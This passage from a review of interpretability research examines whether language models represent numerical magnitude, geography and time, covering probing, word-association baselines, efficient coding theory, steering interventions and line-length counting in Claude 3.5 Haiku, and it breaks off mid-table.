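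In efficient coding theory, frequency is a cause of compression rather than a rival explanation. Starting from the premise that brains use a lot of energy, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, work out how a limited population of noisy neurons should be allocated across values, given how often each value occurs. Common values should be distinguished more finely. If small numbers are more common, a magnitude scale should give them more room.

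In a simple version of the theory, the room around each number is proportional to its probability raised to a power q. The power depends on the goal. It is 1 if the system should use every part of the scale equally often, and one derivation that minimises average error gives 1/2. When probability is proportional to n^(−a), adding up the room from 1 to n gives a logarithm if a·q = 1 and a power law otherwise, with

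β = 10^(1 − a·q)

The table shows the result for three values of a. The first is Cacioli's estimate for numbers in training text, and the last is close to the value for number words in books.

| a | β if q = 1/2 | β if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |

In both columns β is higher when the counts fall less steeply, which is the direction Awad's group found. But the theory predicts a logarithm only for certain pairs of a and q. Researchers need to fix q before seeing the spacing, because otherwise they can fit almost any compressed scale.

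The theory might apply to language models even though they don't have a brain's energy limits. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, makes them more sensitive to common features, even when nothing limits their capacity. The researchers also found this pattern in networks they trained to recognise objects. These results don't show whether it extends to numerals in text.

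Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, tested another prediction. In animals and people, the noise in stored magnitudes grows with the number, and efficient coding is supposed to explain both this and the logarithmic spacing. Cacioli put each of the 26 numbers into five sentences and measured how much that number's hidden states varied along the main direction on which the numbers lay. In three models the variation fell as numbers grew, and on the fitted curves the variation at 1000 was between 23 and 56 per cent of the variation at 1.

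Cacioli concludes that the frequencies of numbers in text produce the spacing but not the noise. This is a fair reading, but the measure is a poor match for noise. A model gives the same hidden state every time it reads the same sentence, so the variation reflects context. This variation had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with log frequency, and Cacioli suggests that the hidden states of common numbers vary more because those numbers appear in more kinds of sentence. But frequency falls as numbers grow, so we can't tell from the correlation whether frequency or magnitude is responsible.

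The evidence that the expected range of numbers affects precision is better in people. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people judged sets of items less precisely when the experimenters drew the numbers from a wider range, and the size of this effect depended on the task. If people used a fixed logarithmic scale, their precision would not change with the range in this way.

The frequencies of numbers in text may partly reflect how people think about numbers. Pajot and colleagues object to treating these frequencies as a fact about the environment, since people choose which numbers to write. Someone who can't tell 97 people from 103 at a glance will probably write "about 100". A model trained on such text could acquire a compressed scale because the people who wrote the text had one.

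### Telling a cause from a code

Frequency in the training data can help a representation form even if the representation doesn't encode frequency. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that a model was more likely to have a simple linear link between related names, such as countries and their capitals, when those names often appeared together in its training data. That link connects France to Paris, but it doesn't encode how common either name is.

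A magnitude scale shaped by frequency differs most clearly from a code for frequency in how it orders numbers. The magnitude scale can leave extra room around 100, but it must still put 100 between 99 and 101. A frequency code puts 100 outside them because it appears in text more often than either. The test with round numbers can therefore distinguish the two in existing models.

Retraining a model on text with different number frequencies would be a stronger test. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016), in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, did something similar with people. Students learned new symbols for the numbers 1 to 9, then judged which of two symbols stood for the larger number. A group of 14 who saw every symbol equally often were slower when the numbers were close together, but no slower when the numbers were large. Another group of 13 saw the symbols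 for small numbers more often, as in everyday life, and were slower both when the numbers were close together and when they were large.

Frequency therefore seems to explain why people find large numerals harder to compare, but not why they find numerals close in value harder. One weakness is that the check on whether students had connected the symbols with quantities gave no significant result in either group. *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2026) found that with dots, where the quantity is visible, frequency had only a small effect on speed and no significant effect on errors.

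The same design would give different results for the two kinds of code in a language model:

| Frequencies in the training text | Code for frequency | Magnitude code shaped by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Small numbers more common | In order of size, compressed | In order of size, compressed |
| All numbers equally common | No order | In order of size, evenly spaced |
| Frequencies unrelated to size | In order of frequency | In order of size, with more room around common numbers |

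Simply making large numbers more common than small ones would not distinguish the two codes. Both would then place the numbers along a line in order of size, with the small numbers squeezed together, because the direction of a line in the hidden states is arbitrary.

Researchers would also have to change the frequencies without destroying the text's information about quantity. Replacing numbers at random, as Fu's group did, removes the connection between a number and its context. Repeating or dropping whole passages would preserve that connection but would also change how often their topics appear in training.

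## Do decoded maps and timelines go beyond word associations?

Digit count and word frequency can't explain how a probe decodes a map from a language model, because a name like "Lyon" has no digits and its frequency doesn't determine its latitude. But Lyon appears in text with words such as "Rhône" and "France", and other French places appear with many of the same words. A model that learned only these associations would give neighbouring places similar hidden states, and a probe could turn those similarities into coordinates.

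### Maps and dates from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, decoded coordinates and dates from the Llama-2 models. They ran names such as "Fenway Park" and "Cleopatra" through each model, took the hidden state at each name's last token and fitted a ridge probe to these states. The table shows R² on names not used to train the probe, for the smallest and largest models.

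| Names | Number | Target | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Coordinates | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Coordinates | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Coordinates | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
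| News headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Small neural networks predicted locations and dates from the hidden states little better than the linear probes did. Asking the model for the location or date had almost no effect on the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them. Probes trained without one type of item, such as natural landmarks, mostly still worked on that type. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but accepted that coordinates alone don't make up a full one.

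They also raised the main objection themselves. Suppose a model has one feature for each country and stores nothing else about where a place is. A probe can weight each country's feature by that country's average longitude, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe's training examples rather than from the model.

For example, take three countries centred at longitudes 0, 50 and 100, each with a western and an eastern town.

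| | A west | A east | B west | B east | C west | C east | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True longitude | −8 | 8 | 42 | 58 | 92 | 108 | |
| Country centre only | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Towns swapped in every country | 8 | −8 | 58 | 42 | 108 | 92 | 0.85 |

A map that reverses east and west inside every country still scores 0.85, because most of the variance lies between countries.

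### Fixed word vectors on the same names

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found the same pattern in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its country gives an R² of 0.96, and assigning each person the average death year for their century gives one that rounds to 1.00.

Barenholtz then repeated the probing with static word embeddings, the fixed vectors that methods such as GloVe learn from neighbouring words. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. No network processes the name, so anything a probe finds must come from word associations. With the same probe and the same training and test split, three sets of embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.88 for places and 0.78 for year of death.

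Some of the words behind these scores are easy to interpret. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

Averaging cannot distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, because they share a word vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the items that have such a vector. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude.

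| Source of vectors | R², places | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama-2's on year of death. This is strong evidence that a high R² doesn't require a network that processes names in context. But the article vectors have a considerable advantage, because Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the data.

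Pythia has about the same R² as the article vectors but half their median error in kilometres, and Llama-2's median error is less than a third of theirs. R² squares the errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can lower it substantially even when the other predictions are precise. The extra accuracy seems to come from processing the name, because R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude when Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's own input vectors over the tokens of each name.

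### Order within countries and centuries

A map should also show which of two French towns is further north. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. A probe that captured only the country would score 0. For latitude, Llama-2 scored 0.35, Pythia 0.20 and GloVe 0.06. For longitude, the scores were 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its country, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences this probe predicted within countries were mostly noise.

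Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century. This describes the probe's predictions well, but the hidden states also contain information about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. Its correlation within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe had probably used most of its weights to separate countries, since that accounted for nearly all of the score. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this finer ordering can't be linearly predicted from averaged word vectors.

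Llama-2-7B reached 0.80 on Gurnee and Tegmark's US places, which Barenholtz did not test. These places all lie in one country, so country membership cannot explain the result, but state membership could, in the same way that country membership explains the world map. If the US were a seven-by-seven grid of square states with places spread evenly across it, knowing a place's state would explain 1 − 1/7², or 98 per cent, of the variance in each coordinate.

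The result for centuries is weaker evidence against a timeline than it looks. Llama-2's correlation within centuries was only 0.12, but its dates are too imprecise for a much higher one. Among the figures in the table above, death years have a standard deviation of 482 years, so an R² of 0.82 means a typical error of 482 × √0.18, or about 204 years. Dates spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of only 29 years. A true timeline with random errors of 204 years would therefore give a correlation within centuries of

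29 / √(29² + 204²) ≈ 0.14

This is almost what Llama-2 scored, and the article vectors scored 0.14 too. The test cannot distinguish an imprecise timeline from a set of finer associations. A perfect score for knowing the century is also unsurprising, because the dates cover nearly 2,800 years and a list of centuries over that span is already a fairly detailed timeline.

### Leaving out whole regions

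If a model stores only country labels, a probe trained without French places has no weight for the label "France". Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. They scored each place by the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5 and lower is better. For Llama-2-70B, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when they left the country out. Leaving out a century hardly changed the score, with values of 0.115 and 0.119.

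When a country is left out of training, the probes usually place it in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because features for broader regions could also explain it. For example, a feature for Western Europe would help a probe trained on Belgium and Spain place France.

Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, which removes many of these broader clues. Every set of vectors then did worse than predicting the average coordinates of all the places. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Its median longitude error in the Americas was 153 degrees, compared with 8 degrees overall when the test places came from continents included in training.

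This test is hard even for a model with a good map. Without the Americas, the probe's training data contains almost no western longitudes, so the probe has to extend a straight line far beyond its examples. Longitude also wraps around, so a place at 179 degrees east is close to one at 179 degrees west, but the probe treats them as opposite extremes. The Europe result is stronger evidence against the map, because the median longitude error was still 24 degrees even though Europe's longitudes lie between those of the Americas and Asia.

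Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and left out each in turn. Llama-2's R² over all five was 0.19, compared with −0.11 for GloVe. The failures were mostly in the earliest and latest periods, where Llama-2's median errors were 509 and 337 years. For the three middle periods, its median errors were 97 to 133 years, compared with 101 years when the test figures came from familiar periods.

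Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found the same limit in vectors for daily news. They could order days between their example dates but not days beyond them. They suggest that the vectors follow changes in topics rather than a general scale of time, which would explain why the ordering fails once the news topics change.

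### How word associations produce circles and timelines

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how word associations can create such shapes. Let P(i) be how often word i appears in text, and P(i, j) how often words i and j appear close together. Their measure of association is

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)·P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)·P(j)]

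It is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 when they do so twice as often. Methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate M. (A dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results.)

Suppose M for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January goes with February as strongly as November goes with December. No month is then special, and the vectors must look the same from every month. Karkada and colleagues prove that each principal component is a wave. If association falls smoothly with distance, the two strongest components place month m at

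(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

which is a circle with the months in order.

Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. Karkada's group found that the associations between years fall roughly exponentially with their distance in time, as exp(−distance/σ), where σ sets how quickly they fall. If x runs from −1 at the first year to 1 at the last, the main component is proportional to sin(kx), where k solves k + arctan(σk) = π. For years from 1700 to 2020 and a σ of 160 years, which is 1 on the x scale, k is 2.03. The table gives the positions for the second half of the range, and the first half mirrors them.

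| Year | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1980 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on main component | 0 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The gaps shrink towards the end of the range, and the order of the last years reverses, although every 40-year step is equivalent in this example's text. PCA can therefore show compression caused by the ends of the range rather than by a compressed scale. A linear probe can recover the year because it can straighten the curve by adding higher-frequency waves from the other components.

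The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Gemma's hidden states also reflected surface features. Years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar hidden states because the model splits years into digits. Among US states, the strongest direction separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Karkada's group removed that direction before comparing the others with a map. A hidden state can evidently contain both the number of tokens in a name and the place's location.

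When the researchers set every association between months to zero, word vectors with 1,000 entries still put the months in a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information, because the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. The circle therefore reflects more than which months appear together, but it still comes entirely from word associations.

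*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including that of a sphere. Using only word associations in four astronomy books, with 131,000 tokens in total, Storan and colleagues partly recovered the positions of celestial objects in the sky. The cosine between true and recovered directions averaged 0.55, where 1 would be exact. Language models show the same pattern more sharply, as Storan and colleagues would expect if the models have seen far more such text.

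### Interventions on space and time

Static vectors can show what a probe could read from associations, but not what a language model does with its hidden states. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) combined probes with interventions to test this. It studied the layout of objects in short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", not geography. The researchers found directions for six relations in a Llama-3.2 model, pushed its hidden state along one of them and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the direction of the push in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 per cent for "right", 62 per cent for "in front" and 5 per cent for "behind".

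The direction vectors also combined in a way that suggests a common space. Along the main components, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the vector for "diagonally above and right". In the full hidden state, the cosine similarity was only 0.39.

Word associations could explain both results. The combined description contains "above" and "right", so even averaged word vectors should roughly add up. Pushing the model's activations towards "above" may also just make the model more likely to produce that word. A better test would be to push the model's representation of the cup above the table and then ask which object is underneath, because the model would have to infer the answer from the new layout.

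An older experiment on geography has a similar weakness. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the hidden states of city names in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, then checked whether the model named the right country. Moving the decoded coordinates closer to the truth raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. The intervention clearly disrupts something the model needs, but a country label for each city would be enough to do this task.

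Dates provide a finer test. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) fitted a curve to Llama-2-7B's hidden states for release dates, using Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books. Pushing hidden states along the curve shifted the release years the model gave. These dates cover only 70 years, so century labels can't explain the effect. Decade labels might explain part of it, because Modell found that the hidden states separate by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s.

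### Are word associations a surface artifact?

Word associations are not a surface feature in the same sense as digit count. A person who knows nothing about quantities can count the digits in "200", but nobody can tell from the letters in "Lyon" that the name often appears near "Rhône". A model has to learn this from other texts, which contain the association because Lyon is on the Rhône. When a probe recovers coordinates from static vectors, this may mean that the language model has no map, or that the static vectors contain a rough one.

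Barenholtz claims that researchers can't use decoding accuracy, even on new names, to distinguish a model of the world from word associations. This doesn't mean that language models lack models of the world, and Barenholtz does not claim that they do. Barenholtz points out that the largest language model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, and recommends that researchers report every decoding result next to a static baseline on the same items.

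On Yetman's account, whether a state is a representation depends on whether the system uses the state's information to produce robust behaviour, not on where the information came from. A language model that used learned associations to work out distances and directions would represent places, even if it had learned everything from which words appear together. GloVe's vectors carry some of the same information, but GloVe doesn't use it.

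Researchers who claim that a model has a map need to show that it can locate places when word associations don't give the answer. Barenholtz suggests using items whose described location conflicts with their names. Changing the word order is an even cleaner test. If Arvik is an invented town, "Arvik is north of Nairobi" and "Nairobi is north of Arvik" contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical. A model with a usable map should place Arvik north of Nairobi after the first sentence and south of it after the second, and its answers about which other cities are closer to Arvik should change to match.

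Researchers who think word associations can explain the decoded maps need a baseline that identifies places from their names and comes close to the Llama-2 probe's median error of 758 km. They should also be able to predict the probe's mistakes. Australia shares a language and many institutions with Britain but has less in common with its neighbour Indonesia. If associations determine the layout, the probe should misplace Australian towns towards Britain more often than towards Indonesia.

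## Does a model use the magnitude that a probe finds?

A hidden state can contain a number's magnitude even if the model doesn't use it to answer. Earlier interventions don't settle whether the model uses it, because Zhu's group checked only whether answers got larger, and Levy and Geva changed individual digits. A stronger test moves a number along a magnitude scale and checks whether the answer changes as the scale predicts.

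### Pushing along a direction and removing it

The researcher first fits a linear probe for magnitude and rescales its weights to length 1, which gives a direction d. While the model runs, she pushes the hidden state h along that direction:

h′ = h + α·d

Here α is the dose. Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h is (2, 1, 7). The probe's prediction is 2, which means 100 if the probe predicts base-10 logarithms. A push with α = 1 changes h to (2.6, 1.8, 7) and raises the prediction to 3, which means 1000. If the model uses this scale to compare the number with 500, its answer should change. A negative dose should have the opposite effect, and the effect should grow with the size of the dose.

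Any large push can disturb a model, so the researcher repeats the experiment with pushes of the same length in random directions. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, a random push typically moves the magnitude reading about 1/64 as far as a push along d. A single random direction is a poor control because the effects of random directions can vary widely. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a push along a hand-built direction flipped a model's choice 48 per cent of the time, which is within the range of 16 to 58 per cent for 20 random directions.

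A successful push shows that the direction can affect the output. To find out whether the model needs the direction, the researcher removes it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives a formula for this, which it applies to a direction that separates languages:

h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)·d

Here μ is the average hidden state, and the first dot between brackets and d is a dot product. The formula sets every number's position along d to the average and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

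The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model compares 100 and 1000 by storing each number's base-10 logarithm along two separate directions and averaging the two copies. Pushing one copy far enough changes the answer. Removing that copy by setting it to 2.5 for both numbers makes the averages 2.25 and 2.75, so the model still answers correctly. A push can also change the answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) treats as a separate question whether a successful push recreates a state that the model naturally uses.

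### Logarithmic spacing in 26 numerals

Cacioli's study is the most thorough attempt to connect how a model spaces numbers with how it uses them. Cacioli publicly registered seven hypotheses before collecting data, then averaged the hidden states for each of 26 numerals from 1 to 1000 over five sentences and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

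In all 16 of the later layers of both models, differences between the numbers' logarithms fitted the distances better than differences between the numbers themselves. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance, and the linear one explained 14 to 32 per cent. The rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic formula and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Cacioli checked these correlations by shuffling the numbers' labels 10,000 times, which is the right test because the 325 distances come from only 26 numbers and so aren't independent. The logarithmic formula also fitted better in a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, but it explained at most 54 per cent of the variance outside the last layer.

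Cacioli also fitted a power law, in which the distance between two numbers depends on |n₁ᵇ − n₂ᵇ|. An exponent b of 1 gives a linear scale, and one near 0 gives a logarithmic one. The best-fitting exponent was about 0.01 in all three models. They may agree so closely because the fitting procedure stopped at the lowest value it allowed, in which case the true spacing could be more compressed than a logarithm.

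Cacioli credits 55 to 63 per cent of the variance to log magnitude and 8 to 15 per cent to digit count, in each case after accounting for the other. This is good evidence that the model does not represent digit count alone. But apart from 15 and 150, every number in the set is either a single digit or a single digit followed by zeros. A system that read only the first digit and the digit count could therefore produce almost the same spacing.

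The control for frequency used 26 nouns to which the models assigned about the same probability as the numerals. The nouns did not form a line like the numerals did, as they should have if hidden states were arranged by frequency in general. Distances between nouns had a rank correlation of 0.41 to 0.66 with differences in meaning and 0.04 to 0.17 with differences in frequency. This makes a general frequency scale unlikely, but nouns differ in meaning in so many ways that a modest effect of frequency would be hard to see. Numerals differ in fewer ways, so frequency could matter more among them.

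The spacing also passed two further controls. It was the same when Cacioli ran the models with a different numerical precision, and it correlated with the numeral in the sentence (0.93) but not with the rest of the sentence (about 0).

### Comparing quantities

Cacioli then asked the models which of two quantities was larger. Some questions mixed formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and others required rough arithmetic, such as whether 47% of 89 is more than 38% of 112. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be about 50 for guessing.

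| Task | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed formats | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Rough arithmetic | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Quantities in a short story | 90.6 | 86.3 |
| Two numerals | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Two durations | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Two distances | 49.7 | 50.0 |

If a model compares noisy magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, its accuracy should depend on the ratio of the two numbers. On the mixed formats, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2 per cent at a ratio of 3. Cacioli estimates that Llama needs a difference of about 20 per cent to tell two numbers apart, which is within the human range, although the confidence interval runs from 4 to 36 per cent. The accuracies don't fit that estimate well. A person with a 20 per cent threshold would be right about 57 per cent of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and almost always at a ratio of 3. Llama's accuracy rises much less,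 so many of its mistakes probably come from misreading the expressions rather than from imprecise magnitudes.

Cacioli had required both models to pass, so the hypothesis failed when Mistral's accuracy followed the absolute difference better than the ratio. Cacioli attributes the failure to a broken readout, citing Mistral's 50 per cent on plain numerals, where it favoured one answer position. But in the intervention experiment, both models answered at least 97 per cent of numeral comparisons correctly. Mistral can evidently compare numerals, and its 50 per cent probably reflects how the question was asked.

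Of the seven hypotheses, only logarithmic spacing held in both models. Another predicted that precision would fall as numbers grow, but the measure used to test it is doubtful. Cacioli defines precision as one divided by the distance between neighbouring numbers. On a logarithmic scale, 8 and 9 are closer together than 1 and 2, so for consecutive numbers this measure rises as real precision falls. The study couldn't test whether precision differs between kinds of quantity, because both models' answers about durations and distances were no better than guesses. Results were mixed for the predictions about changes across layers and about the combined effects of distance and ratio.

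The results for durations and distances are hard to accept as a case of a scale that the model doesn't use, though they look like the clearest one because the spacing was logarithmic there too. The problem is the stimuli, which ran from one second to one year and from one metre to 1000 kilometres in mixed units, so the words "second", "minute", "hour" and "day" already put the durations in rough order. In the hidden states, equal durations in different units were less alike than different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not run that version.

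*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) suggests why such questions are difficult. Its interventions steered Qwen3-4B's comparisons of metric lengths most effectively when they acted on two separate differences, one between the numbers and one between the units, both on a logarithmic scale. If a model compares 1 year with 200 days in this way, the number difference favours the days by ln 200 ≈ 5.30, and the unit difference favours the year by ln 365 ≈ 5.90. A model that adds the two correctly chooses the year, but one that gives the unit difference only 80 per cent of its proper weight reduces 5.90 to 4.72 and chooses the days.

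### Early layers and late layers

For the registered intervention, Cacioli fitted a ridge probe to the logarithms of the 26 numbers and pushed hidden states along its direction in 200 comparisons of numerals, at four doses. The models passed on 51.5 and 43 per cent of the trials, below the required 75. They already answered nearly every question correctly, so a push could change little. Cacioli therefore repeated the experiment on the mixed-format questions, which makes the following results exploratory. The third column compares the probe direction's average effect on the answer's probability with that of ten random directions.

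| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to random | Larger dose, larger effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Llama, layer 23 (clearest spacing) | 0.001 | 1.22 | No |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 | Yes |
| Mistral, layer 22 (clearest spacing) | 0.001 | 2.29 | No |

Cacioli concludes that early layers use magnitude, while the later layers, where the spacing is clearest, do not. The effect at Llama's layer 5 looks specific to the direction, since it grew with the dose and had the predicted sign, but it is a change of only 2.8 percentage points. The comparison also used only ten random directions, and a meaningless direction would beat all ten one time in eleven. In Mistral the two ratios are close, so the contrast depends on changes in probability of about one percentage point.

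The paper gives a value of 0.001 for Llama's layer 23 in its table but 0.011 in its discussion, which gives 0.009 for random directions. The discussion's figures are probably right, because 0.011 divided by 0.009 is 1.22. If so, the push at layer 23 was about 40 per cent as strong as the one at layer 5, but random pushes were nearly as strong, so there is still little sign that magnitude matters at layer 23.

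The direction is uncertain, because a probe with 4,096 weights for 26 numbers could have fitted the logarithms along many other directions. As a check, Cacioli required the main PCA direction to correlate with log magnitude at more than 0.80. Digit count correlates with the logarithms of these numbers at about 0.93, so a direction that encoded only digit count would have passed this check.

Even a perfectly chosen direction could fail at layer 23, because the model may have finished comparing the numbers by then. This would also explain why Zhu's pushes at late layers changed nothing. A failure at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model never used the scale.

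### Comparing two-digit numbers

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, followed such a comparison from layer to layer in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. They asked for the maximum of two numbers with two digits each, so digit count could not give the answer. Instead of adding a fixed push, they swapped positions along a direction between two prompts:

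h′ = h + ((s − h)·d)·d

Here s is the hidden state from the other prompt. Some directions come from PCA, and others come from a method that searches for the direction along which swaps best change the answer.

At layer 13, the model represents each number's size along a single direction, although the full hidden states lie on a curve. An attention head, which copies information between tokens, then copies the first number to the second number's position. There, the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a straight line in the plane they form separates cases where the first number is larger from cases where the second is. Six neurons in layer 14 compare numbers within limited ranges, and six in layer 15 combine the results. When the researchers held these 12 neurons fixed, swapping values in the plane had much less effect.

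In one example, the model is asked whether 3 or 10 is larger, and the researchers replace its internal state for the first number with the state from a comparison of 60 with 10. If the swap succeeds, the model answers 3, not 60. The swap changes which number the model treats as larger without changing the digits it writes. We would expect this if the comparison uses a measure of size that is separate from the digits, and it is better evidence for a magnitude than any of Cacioli's interventions.

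This still doesn't prove that the directions represent magnitude. The two numbers in each pair always had different first digits, so a direction that encoded only the order of the tens digits could decide every comparison. Pairs with the same tens digit, such as 52 and 58, would test this. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the directions are sufficient to change the answer. They didn't show that the model fails without them, and it may have other ways to compare numbers.

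This model finishes the comparison by about layer 15, just past the middle. If Llama finishes it at a similar relative depth, Cacioli's layer 23 of 32 was too late.

### Keeping track of line length

Digit count cannot be the cue when the quantity isn't written as a numeral. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word with its space and full stop needs 10. The word doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. However, its input tokens aren't labelled with their character counts, and the text doesn't state the limit.

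Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well by the third line. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, but the average hidden states for 1 to 150 characters form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six directions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with wider ranges for larger counts.

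The causal evidence is stronger than for numerals because it includes both kinds of test. When the researchers removed the directions of the curve at one early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where a line should end and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. It matters more that the damage was limited to line ends, because general disruption would have affected other words too.

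They also changed the count in the example with 42 characters. If μ(c) is the average hidden state after c characters, the edit is

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

Editing only the six directions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. The researchers edited the last two tokens at three early layers, giving the earlier token a count six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent.

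Later layers compare this count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and these heads therefore respond when a line is nearly full. Several heads use different offsets, which together give a finer estimate of the remaining space. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the next word, which it represents along a separate direction.

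Because the researchers knew which heads do the counting, they could cause a mistake on purpose. The characters "@@" mark a new section in files that record changes to code, and some of the heads use them as a starting point for counting. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a new line. Most of the 180 pairs of characters they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code.

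The main remaining confound is the number of tokens since the last line break. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the first layer's heads estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for longer or shorter tokens. A count of tokens alone would already do well. Suppose token lengths average 4.5 characters, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and vary independently. If character counts are spread evenly up to 150, a line contains 17 tokens on average, and the variance that token count can't explain is about 17 × 2.5² = 106. The total variance is 150²/12 = 1875, so

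R² ≈ 1 − 106/1875 = 0.94

with a typical error of 10 characters. Haiku's probes had a typical error of about 5, so its hidden states must contain more than a token count. The edit is less decisive on this point, because the average state after 30 characters is also the average state after about seven tokens, and replacing one count replaces the other. Editing lines with the same number of tokens but different numbers of characters would separate them.

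### Line length in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models that anyone can download. It used 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. The table shows how often four of the models predicted a line break in the right place, and the best R² of a linear probe for the character count.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R² | Layer |
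|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
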